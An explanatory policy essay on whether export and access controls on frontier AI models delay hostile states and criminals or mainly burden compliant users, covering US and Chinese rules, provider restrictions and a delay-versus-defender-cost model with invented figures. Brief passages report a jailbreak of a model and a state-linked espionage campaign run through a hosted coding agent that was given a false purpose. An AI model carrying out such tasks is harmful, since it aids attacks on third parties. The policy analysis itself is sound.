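# Do Export Controls on AI Models Slow Determined States and Criminals, or Only Law-Abiding Users?

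## What is controlled, by whom, and against whom

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government licence before sending goods, software or technology to a foreign person or country. In AI, these controls at first covered computer chips. Since January 2025 the US government has twice extended them to AI models themselves, and in October 2026 China proposed controls of its own. The controls concern frontier models, the most capable at a given time, which a small number of American and Chinese companies make. These companies also refuse customers in some countries, and they sometimes offer a new model only to users whom they or a government have approved (vetted access). Access control means any rule, public or private, on who may use a model or hold a copy of it.

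Officials defend these limits mainly on security grounds. A model that can find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them is useful both to a hospital's security team and to a gang that wants to extort the hospital. Critics argue that hostile states and criminal groups will get the capability anyway, without applying for a licence, so the limits bind only people who obey them. Judging that argument requires evidence of whether controls delay hostile states and criminals, and for how long. It also requires a clear idea of what a government can withhold, because controls on chips, model files and logins fail in different ways.

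### Chips, weights and hosted access

Chips are the oldest target. Training a frontier model, or running one for many users, takes large numbers of specialised processors, and each one has to be made, shipped and installed. Smugglers cannot copy chips, so they gain only as many as they get past customs. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) recount in *Sovereign by necessity?*, a study of what such controls mean for countries without frontier developers. According to them, just two countries, one of which is China, control about ninety per cent of the world's frontier computing power.

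Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, stored as a very large file. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer. Copying it costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot recall a copy, monitor its use or repair its safeguards. Some developers publish the file, making it an open-weight model that anyone may download. A control on weights can therefore work well until they are first stolen or published, but after that it does nothing for that model. The first American rule on weights was plainly drafted with this in mind. The text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, required approved data centres to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and to cap the rate at which information could leave through each interface. Where the permitted rate would still let someone extract the weights within six months,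 the data centre could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed channel.

Most people never handle a model's weights. They have hosted access, which means the model runs on the provider's computers and users reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send requests. The provider can log users' requests, refuse some of them, and close accounts. It can also cut off all users at once, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. However, the provider has to know who its users are, and it often does not. Withdrawing access also does not take back the answers users already have, including answers that a rival developer may have collected to train its own model (distillation).

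### The American legal tools

The main US instrument is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers under a 2018 statute. The regulations cover goods, software, and "technology" in the sense of information. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains the two features that matter most for AI models.

Under the deemed export rule, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. If an Indian engineer opens a controlled file in San Francisco, the law treats the file as exported to India. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents. AI laboratories employ many people who are neither, so a control aimed at foreign adversaries first affects a developer's own research staff.

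The other is the "is-informed" letter. Ordinarily an agency that wants a new rule publishes a proposal and invites comments. BIS can instead write to a single company to inform it that a certain product now needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that BIS sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025 over sales to China, and warns its clients that requirements imposed this way are volatile and can be quickly reversed. The speed is useful for slowing someone down, because a rule that takes a year to write gives its targets a year's notice.

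It is doubtful that any of this reaches a person who only uses a hosted model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers what BIS might claim to control. The weights fit best, since they are the technology itself. But a customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the weights, so controlling them would affect only the foreign employees, not ordinary users. BIS might also claim to control the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool arguably qualifies. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if the developer's filters could not reliably stop them.

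The broadest claim, that any foreign use of the running model is an export, has the weakest legal basis. The United States has not traditionally treated foreign use of American online software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to foreign remote access to controlled technology. The bill would have had little point if everyone agreed that the law already covered such access. Anthropic, the only developer to receive such an order, negotiated instead of suing, so it never brought the question before a judge.

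### From a rule on weights to unpublished review

The first attempt to control models came on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, when BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It put model weights on the control list under a new classification, 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, the entry covered models whose training took 10^26 or more operations (roughly, steps of arithmetic). A computer that performed a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to reach that total. The rule did not cover open-weight models. For closed models above that threshold, the licence requirement applied worldwide, though BIS wrote exceptions for companies from eighteen close allies, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence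 Diffusion Framework*. Weights trained abroad in data centres full of controlled chips also counted as subject to US law, even if no American had made the model.

The rule deliberately left two large openings. In the conditions for approved data centres that AGORA reproduces, BIS did not prohibit API access to models, and said that it would do so only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. It also exempted the intentional publication of weights. A foreign ministry could therefore use a controlled model through an API, and a developer could publish the model's weights to the entire world, while a private transfer of the same weights to one foreign company needed a licence. This makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft or the quiet diversion of weights to a rival state, but it would have done very little to stop misuse by people who need only to ask the model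 questions.

Under the timetable in BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with the rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department began to withdraw it and told enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Kirkland's *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The department promised a replacement, but Woodward and Rogoyski report that none followed. The only general American rule on weights therefore produced no evidence on whether it would delay anyone, and people who cite it as a success or a failure are guessing.

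The Commerce Department imposed the next control without rulemaking. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could access the company's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the requirement on 30 June.

A less formal control developed alongside that order. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a review in which developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, adds that a classified threshold determines which models are "covered", and that the government sees them before any other partner does. Participation is voluntary on paper, and a clause in the executive order denies any intention to create mandatory licensing. In practice, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group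 of partners, at the government's request and after telling officials who was taking part. The wider launch waited for government approval, which Axios reported on 8 July.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, states the critics' view in its title. The Center is a persistent opponent of the administration, but HSF Kramer, which is not, also asks how voluntary a review can be when the government has just shown what it may do to a developer at 90 minutes' notice. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not tell: which models it covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers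 from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent sources. The secrecy matters for democratic accountability, and it also prevents outsiders from measuring whether withholding models slowed anyone, because they don't know which models the government withholds, from whom or for how long.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which does two things that differ in legal force.

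The first is a proposal to add 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The ministries published a draft list and invited comments until 15 November, but by early December there was no sign that they had adopted it. Twenty-three of the entries concern AI. The day the ministries published the draft, a spokesperson for the Ministry of Commerce (2026) said that it would, for example, ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. The business news site 财新网 (Caixin), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), reported that the restricted category also includes models with more than two trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights.

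The second part has been in force since the day of the announcement. Until the final catalogue takes effect, anyone who exports a technology on the draft list must first register the deal on the ministry's platform, giving the names of both parties, the destination, the intended use and the expected price. This reporting requirement covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad, and cases where the technology's owner comes under foreign control, including deals already under way. It lets Beijing see who is buying before it decides which exports to stop.

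The draft treats hosted access in the opposite way to the American order of June. According to the spokesperson, installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but offering it to foreigners through an API, an app or an online service would not. Technology that is already public stays outside the list, and a company that wants to publish a restricted model's weights would get an automatic licence. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would exceed the size threshold, but anyone can already download it.

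The Chinese draft therefore closely resembles the withdrawn American rule of 2025. Both restrict the private transfer of closed models but allow models to be rented or published. The ministry says it is worried that non-state or malicious actors might obtain attack technology, but the draft would hardly hinder them from obtaining large general models. Even an automatic licence, however, would require companies to ask before they publish, which would give the ministry an opportunity to refuse. Some governments treat Chinese open-weight models as insurance against Washington, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn them that Beijing's calculation could change.

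### Limits that companies set themselves

Developers restricted access before governments told them to. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking API traffic from countries where it does not offer its services, including China. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in places it does not serve, wherever those companies operate. This rule would exclude a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, which a restriction based only on location would allow. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave vetted access to a few dozen security vendors and large technology companies, along with the US government.

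A provider needs different evidence to establish a customer's location, ownership and nationality. It can see roughly where a connection appears to come from and who pays the bill. To learn who owns a customer, it needs corporate records, which can be out of date or false. Nationality is even harder to establish. In June 2026 Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so Americans also lost access to the models under an order about foreigners. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. More checks of this kind should make the next order narrower for honest customers. Their effect on customers who lie depends on how well the provider verifies the answers.

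### Four kinds of user

The argument about controls often runs together people who have little in common. It helps to keep four groups apart.

States have the most ways to get around export controls. A government whose country has frontier developers, as China does, can wait for them to catch up, and its intelligence services can recruit insiders, steal files or pose as customers. Few other states can build a leading model themselves, because the cost of training one grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, according to the estimate that Woodward and Rogoyski use. But a state can spy with a model it did not train. In 2025 a group that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese state ran an espionage campaign through Anthropic's hosted coding agent, after giving it a false account of the work's purpose.

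Organised criminals want money and can do great damage in pursuing it. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. A gang has money and patience, though less of both than a state, and it does not need the best model, only one that earns more than it costs. A control that leaves the second-best model freely available may do little to hinder a gang. Such states and gangs are the determined actors in this debate, because they are willing to spend money and time and to break rules.

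Low-skilled individuals stand to gain more from a capable model than skilled operators do. It may let them carry out an attack they could not write alone, much as people with hardly any training now build working software by describing what they want. They are also easier to deter, and an identity check, a fee or a risk of arrest may be enough. People whom a modest rise in cost, effort or risk would stop or slow are marginal actors. If controls prevent any harm, much of it is probably harm that marginal actors would have caused. Membership of this group is not fixed, since a model that does most of the work can turn an idle troublemaker into a competent one.

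Compliant users obey an access control even when they could evade it, so it is almost certain to affect them. They include the foreign engineer at an American laboratory, the bank in an allied country and the team that patches a hospital's servers. They can lose security as well as convenience. Woodward and Rogoyski describe organisations with old systems and small budgets that face attackers who use AI but cannot adopt AI defences themselves, and they argue that a whole country can end up in the same position if another state's export decision cuts it off. Compliant users may still be able to switch models, however. A firm that loses a hosted American model can download a Chinese open-weight one the same afternoon without breaking any rule, and the American provider can then no longer see the firm's requests.

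## The argument that controls bind only those who obey them

The critics' complaint that access controls bind only the obedient rests on four premises:

1. Determined actors can get the restricted model, or another that serves them as well.
2. Compliant users lose it.
3. Compliant users include the people who defend against those determined actors.
4. What the defenders lose outweighs what the attackers lose.

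If all four are true, the control does more harm than good.

### Who makes the argument

Security professionals made most of this argument in June 2026, after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. SC Media reported that it drew 126 signatures within days, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The government had been alarmed by a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), but they wrote that it only let users have code reviewed for security flaws. They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, other Anthropic models and Kimi 2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could do similar work.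 They added that Chinese open-weight models trailed the best American ones by only months, and that the Chinese government probably had better models it had not published.

They argued that the programmers and security teams defending software have to repair new code and decades of old code before adversaries exploit it. They asked for regulation that rests on scientific evidence and restricts no more than public safety requires.

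Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that defenders must assume their adversaries already use frontier models, or earlier ones almost as powerful, and added that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not." The assumption is prudent for a company planning its defences, since overrating attackers costs it only some money, but it is not evidence that adversaries have the models. A government that made the same assumption would give up every control, including any that worked.

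Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, apply the first premise to a whole country. They write that the gap between Chinese and American AI had narrowed after three years of tightening American controls on chips. By 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 61 per cent of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. They contrast enriched uranium, which a government can lock up, with a commercial model, which is a service with hundreds of millions of users. Cutting off that service, they argue, teaches foreign customers to look for another supplier. They grant that if the safeguards on a model like Mythos failed, a hostile actor could gain real advantages against fragile financial and infrastructure systems.

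Their evidence does not show that controls had no effect. A gap that narrowed under controls might have narrowed faster without them, and usage reflects price as well as ability. They also report that Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed limited exports, because it wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Any Chinese shortage of chips is therefore partly Beijing's choice, so the size of the gap does not measure the effect of American controls. They also argue mainly against the hope that controls will preserve an American economic lead. A control could fail to do that and still keep an extortion gang from using a model for a year.

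Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, raises a problem that the four premises leave out. He argues that when governments restrict access "without governed alternatives", people move to informal channels and to providers outside Western rules, where hardly anyone can audit what they do. If governments paired restrictions with monitored and subsidised cloud services, he would expect more of the activity to stay visible, although people set on evading oversight would still leave.

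The most detailed academic version of this argument concerns crime. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) consider a skilled group that wants money and is short mainly of human labour. Designing an attack for one victim took so long that such a group used to choose between pursuing a few rich targets and launching generic attacks on many. AI agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the group can now tailor attacks to many victims with little labour, fail most of the time and still profit. The paper's writers argue that access controls "fall apart" once capable models are widely available, that attackers will get the capability, and that defenders therefore need offensive tools of their own to predict attacks. Yet they still favour restricting access to those tools. They would confine them to audited test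 networks and use the findings to build agents that can only defend.

### The firearms slogan

Opponents of gun control have long made a similar argument with the slogan "When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns." A thread on a linguists' mailing list that includes Horn's *Slogan* (2013) dates it to December 1967. Popik's *When guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns* collects mentions in 1970s books and magazines of bumper stickers bearing the slogan.

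The law professor Dorf (2016) points out in *When Guns Aren't Outlawed* that the slogan is true by definition, since anyone who has a gun illegally is an outlaw. He traces its persuasive power to two further claims: that people willing to break a gun law are also likely to commit other crimes with the gun, and that those crimes succeed more often when the victims are unarmed. Critics of AI controls likewise need claims about who breaks the rules and what happens to people who follow them.

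Horn recalls parodies of the slogan, such as that when car theft is outlawed, only outlaws will steal cars. That is equally true, but nobody takes it as a reason to legalise car theft. As the parody shows, the fact that some people break a law does not mean that it deters nobody. The parody does not refute the whole argument, however, because guns and AI models have honest users who can suffer from a ban, and car theft does not. It takes research on illegal markets, not a slogan, to establish whether gun laws keep guns from criminals.

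The claim about who breaks the rules is weaker for AI than for guns. Gomes cites a spring 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools against the rules. Most of those employees presumably wanted to finish their work. The number of people who evade an access control is therefore a poor guide to how many attackers do.

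### How determined, and how good a substitute?

The premise that determined actors will get the model anyway depends on what "determined" means. If it means "certain to succeed", the premise is true by definition but doesn't show how many such actors exist. If it means only that they are willing to spend money and break rules, some determined actors will fail. A gang, for instance, may turn to other crimes when access costs more than it expects to earn. Zhuo and colleagues consider AI-driven attacks inevitable, but they also describe an attacker who responds to costs, and they concede that technical safeguards might slow misuse for a time.

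Controls can also limit access without preventing it entirely. Someone who rents a hosted model under a false identity can use it only until the provider notices. Attacking thousands of targets requires heavy use, and therefore either many accounts or a copy of the weights and enough chips to run them. A group that has to rebuild its access every month loses working time. Even partial limits can therefore reduce the number of attacks, which matters more than the quality of each attempt in the cheap, high-volume crime that Zhuo and colleagues describe.

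In defending checks built into AI chips, Gomes writes that door locks do not prevent every burglary, and that the right test is whether a measure makes evasion meaningfully more costly and complicated. That test is sensible, and it should apply to controls on models too. One of his examples is a smuggling network that used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Justice Department broke it up. The case shows that people evade chip controls on a large scale and that enforcement sometimes stops them, but it doesn't show how many chips would have moved without the controls.

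The claim that controls bind only those who obey them can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, determined actors lose neither time nor reliability, so any loss to defenders, however small, would outweigh theirs. This is very hard to prove. On the loose reading, determined actors get something nearly as good a few months later. This is much easier to believe, but a few months may matter, so critics have to compare that delay with what defenders lose. Critics who give evidence for the loose reading but draw the conclusion of the strict one have skipped that comparison.

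Even the strict version of the argument leaves out marginal actors, who are also potential attackers. Any harm a control prevents them from doing counts in its favour. Even if the premise were true of every state and organised gang, the conclusion would be false if enough amateurs gave up.

### What defenders lose

Compliant users lose access to a restricted model, but how much they lose depends on what else they can use. This creates some difficulty for the open letter, because if GPT-5.5 and a free Chinese model can do much the same work, the June order took little from defenders as well as attackers. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, a cofounder of the security start-up Embroidery, complained that the letter's statements "contradict each other".

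The critics' argument holds where attackers can use a route that law-abiding users cannot. A gang may use stolen accounts that a hospital would not, and a power company's purchasing rules may forbid a Chinese model that a criminal can run the same day. Capdevielle's remark about policy describes a real disadvantage in such cases. The disadvantage is much smaller where the substitute is legal and open to everyone, because defenders lose only some time and perhaps some quality by switching.

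Compliant users include defenders, but many defenders never had the most capable model. Before June, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview only to the roughly 200 members of Project Glasswing, its programme of vetted access. Korman noted that most defenders would still lack access to Mythos's abilities if the order were lifted. Another security specialist, Davi Ottenheimer, opposed the order but criticised signatories who had earlier described Mythos as a threat and now played down what it could do. The signatories know from experience which tools defenders need, but they are less well placed to know what attackers already have, and the changing descriptions of Mythos do not help their case on that point.

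The comparison with guns also fails for defence, because a gun protects its owner and perhaps the household, while a model that finds a flaw in a widely used program can protect every customer who installs the repair, even those who have never used the model. Giving a few hundred software makers early access might therefore do more good than releasing the model to everyone. But this works only for software whose makers still issue repairs and whose owners install them. A water company with an old control system may need help with its own equipment, and giving access to its suppliers' competitors would not provide that help.

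### The case for withholding dangerous capabilities

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-developed defence of controls, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept much of the critics' first premise. They do not try to keep advanced AI from China. They consider security that could withstand a superpower's spies implausible, because it might take years to build and would drive out the Chinese nationals who do much of the research at American AI companies. Their aim is to keep dangerous models from terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors. They therefore consider publishing weights that could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction potentially far worse than theft by a rival superpower, since published weights stay available to everyone permanently.

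They argue from the balance between attack and defence that a technology should spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it gives attackers a catastrophic advantage. They put engineered diseases in the second group, because developing a cure takes time while the disease multiplies by itself. They also include attacks on much critical infrastructure, because operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years or even decades when the machinery cannot stop or the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They make an exception for programs that update often, such as the Chrome browser.

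Supporters of controls also deny that controls must deprive defenders of the models they need. Under "know-your-customer" checks, a provider verifies who its customers are before giving them access to a model's more dangerous abilities. A virologist could then use a model to study pathogens while a new anonymous user could not, and the provider could cut off anyone who tried to misuse it. If such checks work, most defenders keep their access, and the critics' second premise is false for those defenders. The June order had no such provision, and it shut out everybody. The harm it caused is a good argument against abrupt bans by nationality, but it does not show that vetted access would cause as much harm.

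Hendrycks and colleagues claim only that non-proliferation, as they call this policy, gives society time to become more resilient. How much that time helps depends on how quickly defenders can use it, and their point about unrepaired infrastructure partly weakens their case. If a water plant needs ten years to replace a faulty controller, withholding a model for six months leaves the plant almost as exposed as before. A browser maker with early access to the model might be able to find and repair the browser's worst flaws in the same six months. In cybersecurity, at least, a short delay would help most with fast-updating software, which worries Hendrycks and colleagues least. A control would have to last for years to make much difference to slow-moving infrastructure, and that is harder to achieve.

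### Controls as pressure on a developer

American officials defended the June order mostly on other grounds. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said the administration was pushing Anthropic to fix the reported jailbreak and hoped to lift the control quickly, according to New Kerala's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* (2026). Rozenshtein recounts Sacks's claim that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up a few minor flaws that other public models could also find.

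Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made the point more generally in October. Asked whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, he said yes and cited past limits on encryption exports and on foreign nationals' use of technology (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

If the purpose of a control is to make a developer repair its safeguards, it matters much less whether a foreign state could get an equivalent model elsewhere. By that standard, the June order looks like a partial success. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, reports that the administration lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, which is roughly what Sacks said the administration wanted. Cody himself concludes from the reversal that such a restriction is hard to sustain while comparable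 capabilities are available elsewhere.

The order made little sense as an attempt to deny attackers a capability. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that a ban on foreign staff might exclude some of the researchers needed for the repair. Anyone who defends the order as pressure needs to show that the new safeguards stopped misuse that the old ones allowed, and that a less drastic demand would not have produced them.

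### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) oppose non-proliferation as a general strategy. They use the term for any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that the high cost of training is insignificant for a state. Malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, more people can afford it, so a government that wants to keep control must watch and restrict more of them.

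They also argue that restriction creates its own dangers. If a few companies supply everyone, a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread in the 2000s. A society that relies on keeping a model secret is poorly prepared when the weights leak. They prefer resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it whichever model an attacker uses. Their proposals include early-warning systems and incentives for software makers to use AI in defence.

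Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, base their argument about cybersecurity on the balance between attackers and defenders. They judge that balance differently, however, and think automated searches for flaws tend to favour defenders. Their example is fuzzers, which automatically test programs for flaws. Fuzzers have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet they became standard equipment for defenders, who have deeper access to the systems they test. The precedent is useful, but a fuzzer only points to a possible flaw, whereas an AI agent may also write the attack and carry it out.

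Kapoor and Narayanan qualify their position in this later essay. They write that AI might upset the balance again and put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They accept that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run" and that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But they object to making restriction the main defence, because they estimate that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by a few months at most. They also consider it unfair because the burden falls on companies and users who have not caused the harm.

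The two camps therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want a more resilient society, and neither expects controls to last forever. Hendrycks and colleagues think withholding models gives governments time to prepare, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it distracts them from preparing. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call American policy on resilience underwhelming, which is a problem for both sides. If governments do little with the extra months, the delay is worth less, but a policy of openness also relies on the same governments to strengthen hospitals and power grids.

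They also disagree about how to decide under such uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor reject attempts to weigh probable harms against benefits, because they see no reliable way to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe or the benefits lost to restrictions. That makes it hard for them to present the fourth premise, that defenders lose more than attackers, as a measured fact. They argue instead for policies that do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong, and for requiring strong justification before the state restricts people's freedom. Someone could accept those principles and still think that a model able to help design a pandemic pathogen provides that justification.

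People can support wide defensive access without believing that AI is an ordinary technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct for nearly the opposite reason: AI is so unusual that the West must not slow its defenders while adversaries improve their attacks.

### What evidence each premise needs

The premises call for different kinds of evidence, and some facts that people often cite settle less than they seem to.

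| Premise | Evidence that would bear on it | Evidence that would not settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Determined actors get the model or an equivalent | Cases of steady use at scale by states or gangs; measurements of how far freely available models trail the restricted ones; results of earlier controls on similar goods | One leak or false account; a narrowing gap with no estimate of what would have happened without the control |
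| Compliant users lose it | Records of who lost access, for how long, and what they used instead | The number of people whom a rule covers |
| They include the defenders | Records of which defenders used the model and whose systems their repairs protected | The number of security experts who oppose a control |
| Defenders lose more than attackers | Experiments on what each side can do with and without the model; data on attacks and repairs while a control was in force | Testimony from one side; a general claim that AI favours attack or defence |

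Evidence about one type of attacker or harm does not carry over to others. A theft by a foreign intelligence service shows little about whether an identity check would stop a teenager, and a fall in amateur attacks would not prove that controls had delayed a state at all. If experiments found that a model helped defenders more than attackers in browser security, a government would still have to ask whether the same was true of power stations or disease.

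## What a delay is and how it could be measured

Time is the natural common measure for comparing what attackers and defenders lose to a control. Most people who want a capability eventually get it. A control matters because it makes some of them wait, so its value depends on who waits, for how long, and what everyone does in the meantime.

### Delay and lag

Suppose an American company releases a closed model in January, and in September a Chinese laboratory publishes the weights of a model that can do the same work. The lag is the observed time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in models that others can get, which here is eight months. The delay is how much later others get the capability than they would have without the control. If the Chinese laboratory would have finished in July without controls, the delay is two months, but if it would have taken until September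 anyway, there is no delay. Delay can also be negative. If the controls alarmed Beijing into funding a project that would otherwise have finished in November, they brought the capability forward by two months.

Only the September date can be observed. The other dates are when things would have happened without the control, so any figure for delay is an estimate that depends on assumptions. Delay also differs between actors. Although the lag is eight months for both, an intelligence service might steal the American model in February while an amateur waits for the published weights.

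The lag sets an upper limit on the delay. In this example, nobody could have had the capability before January, and anyone able to run the published model could have it by September, so the control cannot have delayed such a person by more than eight months. Critics are right to treat a short lag as evidence of a short delay, provided that the published model is good enough for the attacker's purpose and the attacker has the chips and skill to run it. A long lag is much weaker evidence of a long delay, because the followers might have been slow without any control.

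### Weighing the delay against what defenders lose

A simple formula puts both sides of the argument into one sum:

Net effect = Σ (n × d × h) − b × T

For each group of potential attackers, n is the number of actors, d is their average delay in months, and h is the harm each actor would do per month with the restricted model, beyond what they can already do with the next best tool. The symbol Σ means adding up the product for every group. The harm defenders would avert each month by using the model, compared with their next best tool, is b, and T is the number of months they lack the model. A positive result means the control does more good than harm.

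The figures in the following example are invented, and a "unit" of harm could be any fixed amount of damage.

| Group | Actors (n) | Months of delay (d) | Harm per actor per month (h) | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 10 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Organised groups | 500 | 3 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Low-skilled individuals | 20,000 | 8 | 0.05 | 8,000 |
| Total | | | | 43,000 |

If defenders go without the model for eight months, and would have averted 4,000 units of harm a month with it, the control allows 32,000 units of harm. It prevents 43,000, so its net benefit is 11,000. If defenders would have averted 6,000 units a month, the control allows 48,000 and does net harm of 5,000. The break-even point is 5,375 units a month, which is 43,000 divided by eight.

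States are the most dangerous actors in this example but hardly affect the result. If every state got the model immediately, the control would still avert 38,000 units of harm, and the break-even point would fall only to 4,750. Organised groups matter far more. If they waited one month instead of three, the control would avert only 23,000 units and do net harm even at the lower of the two values for defenders. If critics were right that neither states nor organised groups lose any time, the control would avert only the 8,000 units from low-skilled individuals, and it would be worthwhile only if defenders could have averted less than 1,000 units a month. Other invented numbers could change which actors matter most, but proof that states evade a control will not settle whether it is worthwhile unless states account for most of the harm.

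Reducing T can help as much as increasing d. If vetted access gave defenders their tool back after two months, they would lose 12,000 units at the higher value, and the control would have a net benefit of 31,000 units. This assumes attackers still wait as long as before, which may be false if some of them pass the vetting or steal from a company that has passed it.

The formula is hard to apply. It adds extortion, espionage and deaths in one unit, which requires judging how bad each is. For a rare catastrophe, it multiplies a small probability by an enormous harm, and nobody knows either number well. It also treats each actor's monthly harm as constant, although an attacker's first month with a new tool may be the worst, before anyone has repaired the flaws it finds.

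### What people do with the time

Multiplying harm per month by months of delay assumes that the harm will stop on the same date whenever it starts. Suppose hospitals will finish repairing a set of flaws in December. A gang that gets the model in June instead of March has three fewer months to exploit them, so the delay averts three months of harm. But if the hospitals begin repairs only after the first attack and take nine months to finish, the harm lasts nine months either way, and the control only moves its start from March to June.

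In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner (2025), a policy analyst and former member of OpenAI's board, proposes an alternative to long-term restriction based on this use of time. She uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the gap between the most capable models and those that anyone can get. During it, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For cybersecurity, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, adding new abilities to widely used defensive software before attackers can get them, and planning how an economy would recover from a large attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these as a sketch.

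Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Limited restrictions can delay when a capability becomes widely available, and she supports the existing practice of keeping new models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. Better forecasting can let defenders start preparing earlier. The advantage of forecasting is that a warning six months earlier adds six months to the buffer without taking a tool away from anyone.

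Toner rejects restriction as a permanent solution. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues expect restriction to become less feasible as the number of developers grows, as do Narayanan and Kapoor. Toner has found that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time to adapt, and her own position is close to this.

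She also concedes that the buffer may be too short for reasons besides the slow repair of infrastructure. Several new dangers could arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. In the second case, withholding newer models would give defenders no warning, because attackers would already have the models they needed.

### Why the wait gets shorter

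A control that targets a fixed capability has to contend with the falling cost of reaching it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this process with a simple formula. A developer who spends an amount i on computing power for training gets a model with performance p = f(i). The function f depends on hardware, which affects how much computation the money buys, and on algorithms, which affect how much performance that computation produces. Both improve over time, so the same spending produces a better model next year than this year.

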